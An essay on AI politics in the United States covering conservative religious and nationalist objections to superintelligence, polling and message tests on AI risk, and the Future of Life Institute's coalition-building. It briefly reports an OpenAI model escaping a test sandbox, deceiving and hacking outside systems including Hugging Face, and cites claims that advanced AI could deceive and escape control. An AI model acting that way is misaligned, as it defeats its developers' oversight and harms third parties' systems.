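On the last day, Senator Hawley tied transhumanism to class. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) reports him saying that its goal was to replace the common with something else, "which means replacing common people". In the extracts his office published as *ICYMI* (2025), he moved quickly to ordinary policy. He cited a chief executive's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and he proposed technical standards and possibly age checks for chatbots. Two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump a few blocks away that same day, a contrast that Brad Littlejohn, a conservative Christian writer, described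 in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

In *How Trump Can Save the Future*, a Compact essay that repeats passages from his talk, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies uses Karl Polanyi's idea of a "double movement" to make a case that doesn't depend on predictions about superintelligence. In his history of how England became a market society, Polanyi argued that the state had created that society by siding with merchants, and that people then organised to protect their older ways of life. Toscano sees both movements inside Trump's coalition and wants the president to make them negotiate. He proposes a federal working group on technology and the family, a council to bring religious belief into AI policy, and a summit with labour unions.

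Toscano's main example is trucking, which employs millions of men without college degrees. His institute found that truckers are more likely to marry than men in comparable blue-collar jobs, so he expects driverless trucks to damage families as well as wages. The marriage figures alone cannot show that trucking causes the difference. His proposal is moderate, asking managers, drivers and unions to agree on a plan that leaves time for retraining and keeps some of the work for people. He also denies that the movement is "doomer" or against innovation.

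Steve Bannon, in his closing remarks, granted that AI might bring tremendous benefits but said nobody understood its dangers. He was mainly concerned with who would decide. He mocked Silicon Valley's engineers as autistic, questioned their loyalty to the United States and said he didn't want them making decisions for Americans. The audience applauded. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was asking Trump, in a letter from the conservative group Humans First, for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems.

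### The religious arguments and the technical case

Several of these speeches relied on a religious argument that they left partly unspoken. Brendan Steinhauser, the campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Woolf a short version of it and called it the crux of the right's concern. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. God created human beings in his own image and gave them a special place on Earth.
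2. Nothing else should supersede them.
3. A superintelligence would supersede them.
4. Therefore, people should not build one.

The argument's weak point is the word "supersede". A calculator is better than any person at arithmetic, but no believer thinks it has taken humanity's place. If bearing God's image does not depend on intelligence, a more intelligent machine cannot take that status away. The argument works better if "supersede" means that machines would take over human authority and make the decisions people now make for themselves. But it then depends on a prediction about what superintelligence would do, which theology cannot provide.

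Joe Allen covers transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, wrote the book *Dark Aeon* and later helped to organise Humans First. He defines transhumanism as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human", according to Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*, and considers it essentially a religion. His book and interviews together give this argument:

1. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the human, and this ambition amounts to a rival religion.
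2. The AI industry is acting on it by trying to copy the human mind and then build something greater, a "de facto God".
3. A sufficiently advanced AI would beat humans at persuasion, deception, gathering resources and military strategy. If it could rewrite its own code, it could also multiply, and each copy could pass on new skills to all the others.
4. Building such a god is blasphemous, and even an atheist should find it disturbing.
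5. Therefore, people should resist the project.

Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) quotes a claim from Allen's book about what advanced AI could do. That claim could appear almost unchanged in a paper by an AI safety researcher, but most of Allen's other premises could not.

| Claim | Place in the technical case for AI risk |
|---|---|
| AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass humans | Shared |
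| Such a system could deceive people, gather resources and escape control | Shared, and essential |
| God made humans in his image | Not needed |
| AI developers worship the machine or despise ordinary people | Not needed, since well-meaning developers could also lose control |
| Using technology to go beyond human limits is wrong | Many safety researchers reject it |
| Superintelligence would be wrong even if people could control it | Many safety researchers reject it |

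The last two rows could matter a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, wants research on making humans more intelligent so that they can work out how to control AI. Bovard would call that transhumanism. If researchers did learn to control superintelligence, many of them would want to use it to cure diseases and end poverty, but the religious objection would remain just as strong. The two camps can agree on a halt now, but they would disagree about the conditions for ending it.

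Sceptics reject the claims both camps share. The technology investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data cannot lead to existential risk, except by putting so many people out of work that they revolt. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings are marketing that helps it raise money. But he also said that recent progress might bring human-level AI sooner than he had expected.

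Religious belief does not always lead people to demand a halt to AI development. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted development to speed up, as long as it was done responsibly. Littlejohn thinks conservatives can reject an ideology or a business model without rejecting the technology, which people can still steer. In The American Conservative, a reply to the speeches teased the speakers for calling transhumanism both boring and a threat from hell.

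Pope Leo XIV, whom both Miller and Toscano cited, has since developed a version of the argument unconnected to American nationalism. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he attacks the power of Big Tech in his 83-page letter of May 2026 and warns that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human.

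### Nationalism for and against the race with China

Soon after returning to office, Trump signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* lists similar statements from Vance and from David Sacks, who used the race with China to justify selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nationalists who want to restrain AI therefore have to answer other nationalists, who say restraint would help China.

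Sankar has made the most detailed version of that case. In *The American people are being lied to about AI*, he writes that manufacturing productivity grows by 6% a year in China and by 0.4% in the United States. At those rates, productivity would double in about 12 years in China and about 170 years in America. Sankar thinks AI could close the gap by making each American worker so productive that companies could profitably bring factories home. He told del Guidice and O'Brien (2026), in *US must use AI as 'slingshot' against China or face economic defeat*, about a wire manufacturer that had used AI to raise yields by 50% and cut machine downtime by 20%. He also makes a military argument in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026), where he says the country must rebuild its defence industry to prevent future wars, and that AI companies serve the national interest by working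 with the Pentagon.

Administration officials address the populists' worries about work directly. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, Kratsios (2025) argued that the country had used immigration and cheap labour, at home and abroad, as a substitute for better technology. Vance has said that real innovation makes workers more productive and gives them dignity. On this view, nationalists who want fewer immigrants and more factories should also want more AI.

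In its strongest form, the argument is that China will keep developing AI whatever Washington does. If AI determines which country has the stronger industry and army, an American slowdown would put Americans out of work and make war more likely. The technology would still exist, and China would have more say over how people use it. Sankar adds that AI is a tool with no will, so Americans can choose to use it well. At a forum in March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told him that the race was "a moral fight", according to Fortune (2026).

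Much of this argues for using AI in factories and weapons but gives little reason to build superintelligence. The wire manufacturer does not need a machine that outperforms humans at everything. The figures also come from Sankar, an executive whose company sells such software, and a 50% rise in yields falls far short of making workers "50x more productive", as he promises. The military argument is harder to answer, because a general-purpose model that improves logistics may also be a step towards superintelligence, and a government cannot easily stop work on superintelligence without slowing those improvements.

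Toscano replied that the race would sacrifice what it was supposed to protect. He said that Americans must be willing to give up everything to beat China, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren". This is a strong reply to anyone who values national power for its own sake. But Sankar could answer that military defeat would also ruin the future of American families, and Toscano does not say how much risk of defeat he would accept. In April 2026, an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) more modestly disputed the claim that any regulation at all would let China win.

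Miller went further and denied that anyone could win. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it does not matter which country builds it. He said America and China were racing off a cliff. Once both governments understood this, he argued, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban, since the cheater would destroy itself too. He thought even Xi Jinping might accept the point, because a Chinese superintelligence would take power away from the Communist Party.

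In game theory, this turns the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop. In Miller's version, each side does best by stopping as long as the other stops too. This requires both governments to be nearly certain that control is impossible. A government that thought it had a good chance of controlling a superintelligence, and expected to dominate the world if it succeeded, might still race in secret. Both governments would therefore want inspections, a difficult demand for a movement that distrusts international authority. But the movement's principles allow treaties between independent nations, so national conservatives would find a ban that the two governments enforced themselves easier to accept than a global regulator.

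Bannon is as hostile to China as anyone who favours the AI race. At the same conference he called for a "hard decouple" from China, starting the next morning. The United States could cut China off from American technology without Xi's agreement, but this would slow China only to the extent that Chinese companies need that technology.

### Miller's language and the reaction to it

After the conference, Miller posted the text of his talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and explained that he had started from values his audience already held. He used the vocabulary of borders, loyalty, parenthood and faith, and kept the extinction argument short. He judged the talk fairly successful, citing good questions from the audience, a lot of interest from conservative media and an interview with Allen. This is his own account, and nobody surveyed the audience before and after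 the talk. In the Financial Times' *AI vs MAGA*, he said many people at the conference were worried about jobs, families, culture and education even if AI never became superintelligent. His listeners may therefore have agreed with him without accepting the argument about extinction.

The few readers who commented on the EA Forum mostly welcomed the effort but questioned its honesty and accuracy. One asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism, and said that pretending to share his listeners' fears would be disrespectful and manipulative. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. He accepted modest genetic selection for health or intelligence and objected only to replacing humanity with machines. But his talk had called AI developers apostates to "our faith", so a listener could reasonably have taken him for a believer.

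Another reader, who was glad that Miller had spoken, challenged his claim that people generally become more worried about extinction the more they know about AI. The reader pointed out that thousands of people who know the technology deeply are building it. Miller narrowed the claim to knowledge of AI risk and safety. The reader answered that this could be true simply because worried people study the subject more. The exchange is one small example of how a claim that appeals to a conference audience can make a speaker less credible to technical readers.

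The argument was sharper on LessWrong, a site popular with AI safety researchers, where *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* reproduced parts of Nguyen's report. One commenter thought almost none of the complaints at the conference concerned AI safety. The commenter argued that nationalists would not support global controls on computing power, and that many of them wanted to protect jobs and Christian values from AI but did not care about technical safety research. They could therefore help only as occasional tie-breakers in single-issue campaigns, such as the fight against the moratorium. Another participant replied that allies did not have to agree about everything, and that it was enough if they supported stopping the development of human-level AI for any reason. Safety advocates have continued to argue about such alliances since the conference.

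A third commenter doubted that the allies would remain allies. He argued that Trump's supporters put loyalty to Trump above any principle, so many would drop the issue if Trump told them to, and that others would be satisfied by an AI that repeated conservative opinions. He said he would rather trust the Catholic Church because he considered its concern for human dignity consistent. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI. Miller also argued that national conservatives had influence in Washington and could be useful against people like Sacks, who dismissed AI safety.

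Some evidence suggests that an AI with the right politics would not satisfy them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Nguyen that social conservatives had trusted Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. They turned against Musk when it began offering sexualised characters. Ball, one of the few optimists at the conference, had his own worry about his fellow conservatives. He thought people could have a reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but not if the real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

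## What conservatives and liberals respond to in polls and message tests

At the National Conservatism Conference, Geoffrey Miller spent little time on extinction because he thought many listeners would find it too remote. Pollsters, campaign researchers and academics have since asked thousands of people similar questions. Their results are easy to misread, because a voter can worry about AI, want the government to regulate it, and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

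### Democrats have become the more worried party

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In its latest survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Republicans used to be the more worried party, but Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that Democrats have overtaken them for the first time.

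| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Most of the change in concern about AI came from the two ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. Committed partisans often take their cues from party leaders, so they may have been reacting more to Trump's embrace of the AI industry than to AI itself. Pew's question does not distinguish between the two. Democrats are also now more likely than Republicans to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans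 expected this, compared with 75% and 68% in 2026.

Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13 how high the risk was, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty might well call it a real possibility but not a high risk.

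In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, which ranked lowest of the dangers listed. AI hacking into secure computer systems ranked highest, with 73% considering it a high risk, including majorities in both parties. The loss of many jobs was second at 65%, followed by people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI at 62%.

### Support for regulation

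Pollsters of different political leanings find that most Americans want more regulation of AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% want more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% want less. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, a pollster that conservatives often cite, found in September that nearly two-thirds of voters want the government to regulate AI.

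Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that, when asked to choose, 80% of registered voters would put protecting the public interest first and 19% would put promoting innovation first. More than three-quarters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly conducted the poll of 1,002 voters from May 15 to 18.

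Majorities in both parties still support AI regulation when pollsters describe specific rules. In July the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with survey results for the nation, 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Nationally, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules on it. Nearly as many would require new AI programs to pass a government test before anyone uses them for decisions on matters such as loans, hiring and health insurance claims.

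Republican support for international agreements on AI seems to depend on how the question is framed. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. The Program for Public Consultation found large majorities of both parties in favour of a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Fox's respondents chose between coordination and independence, an old dispute between the parties, while the Program's respondents considered a treaty with a stated purpose. Advocates of a negotiated halt, such as Miller, probably have a larger Republican audience than the Fox figure suggests, as long as they talk about what the treaty would do.

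Navigator also asked whom people trust to regulate AI, and independent experts outside government and the industry came first. This is good news for technocratic advocates, although many of them depend on donors with ties to AI companies.

### Why some polls find a partisan divide

Depending on the question, the gap between the parties ranges from almost nothing to 30 points.

| Position, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
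|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News, May |
| Favour a new federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | 6 | Program for Public Consultation, July |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew Research Center, June |
| Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 | Navigator Research, October |
| See a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH, October |
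| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, September |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), September |
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 | The Pulse of NH, October |
| See a high risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH, October |

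Some of the widest gaps are on questions that involve existing disputes between the parties, which fits the theory of partisan triggers. Inequality has long been a Democratic theme, and in October 2026 a question about whether the federal government was doing enough was partly about Trump.

Timing may also matter. The three smallest gaps come from polls taken before mid-September, when Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and the larger ones all come from later polls, so Republicans may have followed him. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because one poll taken after his remark found both a large gap and small ones. Labow, writing for the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, reports that in this poll of 2,140 adults, taken September 24 to 28, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast. Yet similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the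 government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. About eight in ten adults held each of these views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

In the same poll, however, Republicans were more likely to want the government to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to want it to limit environmental harm. In the Politico poll, Americans were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the danger. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A conservative may therefore agree that AI could destroy humanity and still oppose a slowdown.

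The October poll also bears on Steve Bannon's claim to speak for Trump's base. About six in ten Republicans identified with MAGA, and 80% of them approved of how Trump was handling AI. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. More MAGA Republicans also supported than opposed building data centers nationally. The MAGA activists who have turned against Trump on AI are loud, but most MAGA voters have stayed with him. Safety advocates might find Republicans outside MAGA easier to persuade, even though the safety movement's best-known allies on the right belong to MAGA.

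### How much voters care

AI's salience, or how important voters consider it compared with other issues, is rising from a low level. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup's last poll on the subject before the November election. Navigator found that more Americans than before wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though they put inflation and the economy first.

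An older survey by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, points the same way. In June 2025 it asked about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that lobbyists and officials decide what happens when the public does not care much about a subject. They conclude that advocates need to make the public care more about AI before they can expect strong laws.

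Voters who care about AI may not know which party to support on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Two weeks later ABC and its partners, who had found the parties about level in April, found a Democratic lead of 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither. Rasmussen called the Democratic advantage significant. If this lead grows, Democratic candidates will have a reason to campaign on AI, and Republican politicians a reason to treat it as a Democratic issue.

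People respond differently to local data centers because they expect to live near them. In the October poll, 72% opposed a new one in their own community, including 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

### The Seismic Foundation's test of 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

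They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose a woman sees four messages, about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. From these two choices, researchers can tell how she ranks five of the six possible pairs of messages. Only the order of children and inequality is unknown.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide the result by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a message 100 times and picked it as best 40 times and as worst 10 times, it would score 0.3. A message picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

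Each respondent in the Seismic test worked through 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. Unlike ratings out of ten, this format prevents respondents from giving every message a high score.

Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third, with a modest score. People were more likely to reject messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

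The three messages about children all did about equally well, so the subject seems to work however a campaigner words it. The mental health messages varied much more. One of them, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can change the ranking. Another writer might also have produced better messages about extinction.

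Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to a worldview centred on security, and they think world events at the time probably raised the scores. The result complicates their advice to talk about everyday harm instead of catastrophe, because an attack with an AI-designed weapon would be a catastrophe unlike anything most Americans have experienced. But people already know what weapons do and who might use them. Safety advocates have worried about biological weapons for years, so they can make this argument to conservatives without adopting another group's cause.

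The study offers three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers support the last point with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its letter, and stayed low afterwards. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly on messages about AI.

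In Seismic's survey of five countries, concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) was about as common as concern about its effect on jobs (57%). Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI. The study also cites a 2024 survey by the Institute for Family Studies and YouGov in which only 7% of single young adults were open to an AI partner. Miller's choice to talk about marriage and children at the conference fits these figures.

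MaxDiff measures only relative appeal, so one of the 18 messages had to come last even if all of them were persuasive. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so it cannot show whether reading about extinction made anyone more or less worried. The researchers set out to find a way to mobilise people, and they already doubted that warnings of extinction would work.

### The dial tests and the Hugging Face break-in

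Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran two rounds of focus groups in the summer of 2026 to find a way to make catastrophic risk believable. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

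The script began with problems that people already knew about, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with six policies:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- AI companies keep a "kill switch" for a crisis.
- The government tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
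- Citizens get more say over data centers.

In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Engagious does not explain the difference, but conservatives may have distrusted the three executives, all of whom Bannon had attacked during the previous year's moratorium fight. Listeners may also have wondered why people who call a product dangerous keep building it.

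Between the two rounds, the full extent of an accident at OpenAI became known. One of the company's models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a system during testing. The model engaged in deception and hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and data.

Engagious took the executives out of the script and told this story instead. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who might have dismissed the earlier warnings as scaremongering could now consider an actual event without having to trust a forecast. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* on their own. Trippenbach and colleagues had feared that such films make the danger seem unreal, but hearing about a real incident seems to have led people in these groups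 to use the films to understand the news.

Conservatives then grudgingly accepted regulation. They preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This matches the Maryland surveys better than the Fox News question.

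These results are suggestive but weak evidence about the country. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or which client paid for the work. It also changed several things at once between the rounds. In the new script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had rejected, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have improved the reaction. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to hear either the executives or the break-in, with everything else the same.

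Engagious also tested a script in favour of fast AI development and found its arguments weak. People did not believe promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, and they did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious does not list the need to stay ahead of China, probably the strongest argument with conservatives, among the failures. The script may therefore have been less persuasive than a real campaign would be.

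Safety advocates can also tell the Hugging Face story to conservatives and AI researchers in the same words, whereas Miller had to defend parts of his conference speech to readers on the EA Forum. The break-in is good evidence that a model can get past the barriers its developer sets. It does not show that a model could take permanent control from humanity, and an advocate who used it to prove that would lose the technical audience again.

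### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the civil-rights researchers' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, then measured how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

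This is strong evidence that individual readers do not have a fixed amount of worry. It does not fully answer the critics, whose main complaint was about Congress, because legislators could still neglect present harms even if voters don't.

Messages about present harms can, however, weaken fears of extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises groups that campaign against bias in AI to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, the second statement seemed to reassure people who had said AI might one day "take over". FrameWorks counts this as a benefit because people can then think about what they can control.

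Safety advocates would object that the reassurance doesn't follow, because their argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. A machine that isn't conscious could still break into a computer network. The two groups of campaigners need the public to believe nearly opposite things on this point, so they will find it hard to use the same message even when they support the same bill.

The FrameWorks Institute studied 8,255 people, but the evidence on this point comes from a small share of them. In the first test of the definitions, all 250 participants read a definition, so there was no comparison group, and 21% said it had changed their understanding of AI. The focus groups had 36 participants. The 7,867 people in the main survey experiments answered between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT did not yet exist or was new. People who have since used an AI agent or read about the Hugging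 Face break-in may be harder to reassure with a definition.

### From a persuasive message to a vote or a law

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied why political parties were not fighting over AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024, just before the US presidential election. Some respondents read a statement by a fictional politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, a pessimistic version warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version did some of both. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered policy questions and chose whether to support one of three petitions on Change.org.

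In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The statements mostly moved people away from their initial views. Optimists who read a warning became more worried about jobs, and pessimists who read good news became less worried. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between left and right in these reactions.

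They think this explains the parties' silence in 2024. A party looks for issues that excite its own voters and divide them from the other side's, but political statements about AI pulled people towards the middle. Nobody knew yet which workers would gain and which would lose, so a party could not tell which ones to appeal to. The explanation fits 2024 better than 2026. Pew has found that Democrats and Republicans have since moved in opposite directions, and voters now hear about AI from real politicians they already like or dislike, whereas the experiment used an imaginary politician with no party.

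In the study's control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about 3 points. The pessimistic statement, the kind of warning campaigners use, made people more likely to want government action but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign. The claim in the study's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, is therefore only partly true of such warnings.

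Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but about 3% did so on the website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found any difference in policy views between people who had read different statements. A campaign that persuades someone in the summer may therefore have no effect left by November unless news or further advertising keeps reminding that person of the subject.

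Even a lasting worry may not become a political demand. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Jobs, the theme that did best in the message test, may therefore be less useful in a campaign than its score suggests. Parents who worry about chatbots can more easily identify a company to blame and a law to ask for.

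People may ask for only narrow laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that legislators might stop at age limits or parental controls. Senator Blackburn's willingness to accept a moratorium that exempted laws on children shows how easily this could happen. In Battiston's experiment, people also did not closely match particular worries to particular remedies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts.

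Safety advocates still disagree about whether to lead with messages they consider secondary. They may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction to win support for modest rules, because participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. But a voter who wants incident reports and a kill switch out of concern for jobs or children has no particular reason to support an international halt to superintelligence, especially once a candidate warns that China will not stop.

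## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the September 2026 assembly

The Future of Life Institute, the AI safety nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium, has tried to recruit allies for both modest AI rules and a halt to superintelligence. It published a statement against superintelligence in October 2025 and a longer declaration in March 2026. In September 2026 it brought supporters from the left and right to an assembly in Washington.

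### A one-sentence demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. These conditions give scientists and the public each a veto, so the statement appeals to both experts and populists. It does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, whether other countries would have to join, or how to measure a consensus.

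The institute wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A bishop or conservative broadcaster who thinks he is alone in his worry may keep quiet, but he can speak more safely once he sees that other people with reputations to lose have signed.

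The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories to the new statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement has since passed 71,000 signatures. The center's own 2023 letter on extinction had not proposed a ban. According to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, the signatories include Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. CNA thought Bannon's and Beck's support might reflect growing unease on the populist right. But signing a one-sentence statement takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to work with the other signatories.

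### The meeting in New Orleans

The institute then tried to get people from opposing camps to write something together. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people arrived at a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president.

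Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, had invited them after trying out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan. He had also talked for months with Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The institute also employs people, including a moral theologian, to work with religious groups.

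The guest list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. It also includes AI safety groups such as Encode, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI US, as well as Joe Allen, the *War Room* writer who considers transhumanism a religion. Attendees were not required to sign.

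Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Even for the least popular principle, 94% of those present approved. That figure reflects who was invited more than it reflects national opinion, because the institute had chosen people who were already fed up with large technology companies.

The Future of Life Institute had invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, had produced 23 principles for AI research, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed, along with representatives of Google, Intel and Apple. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice". At earlier events on AI and society, she had seen corporate interests come to dominate the room because of their size and money.

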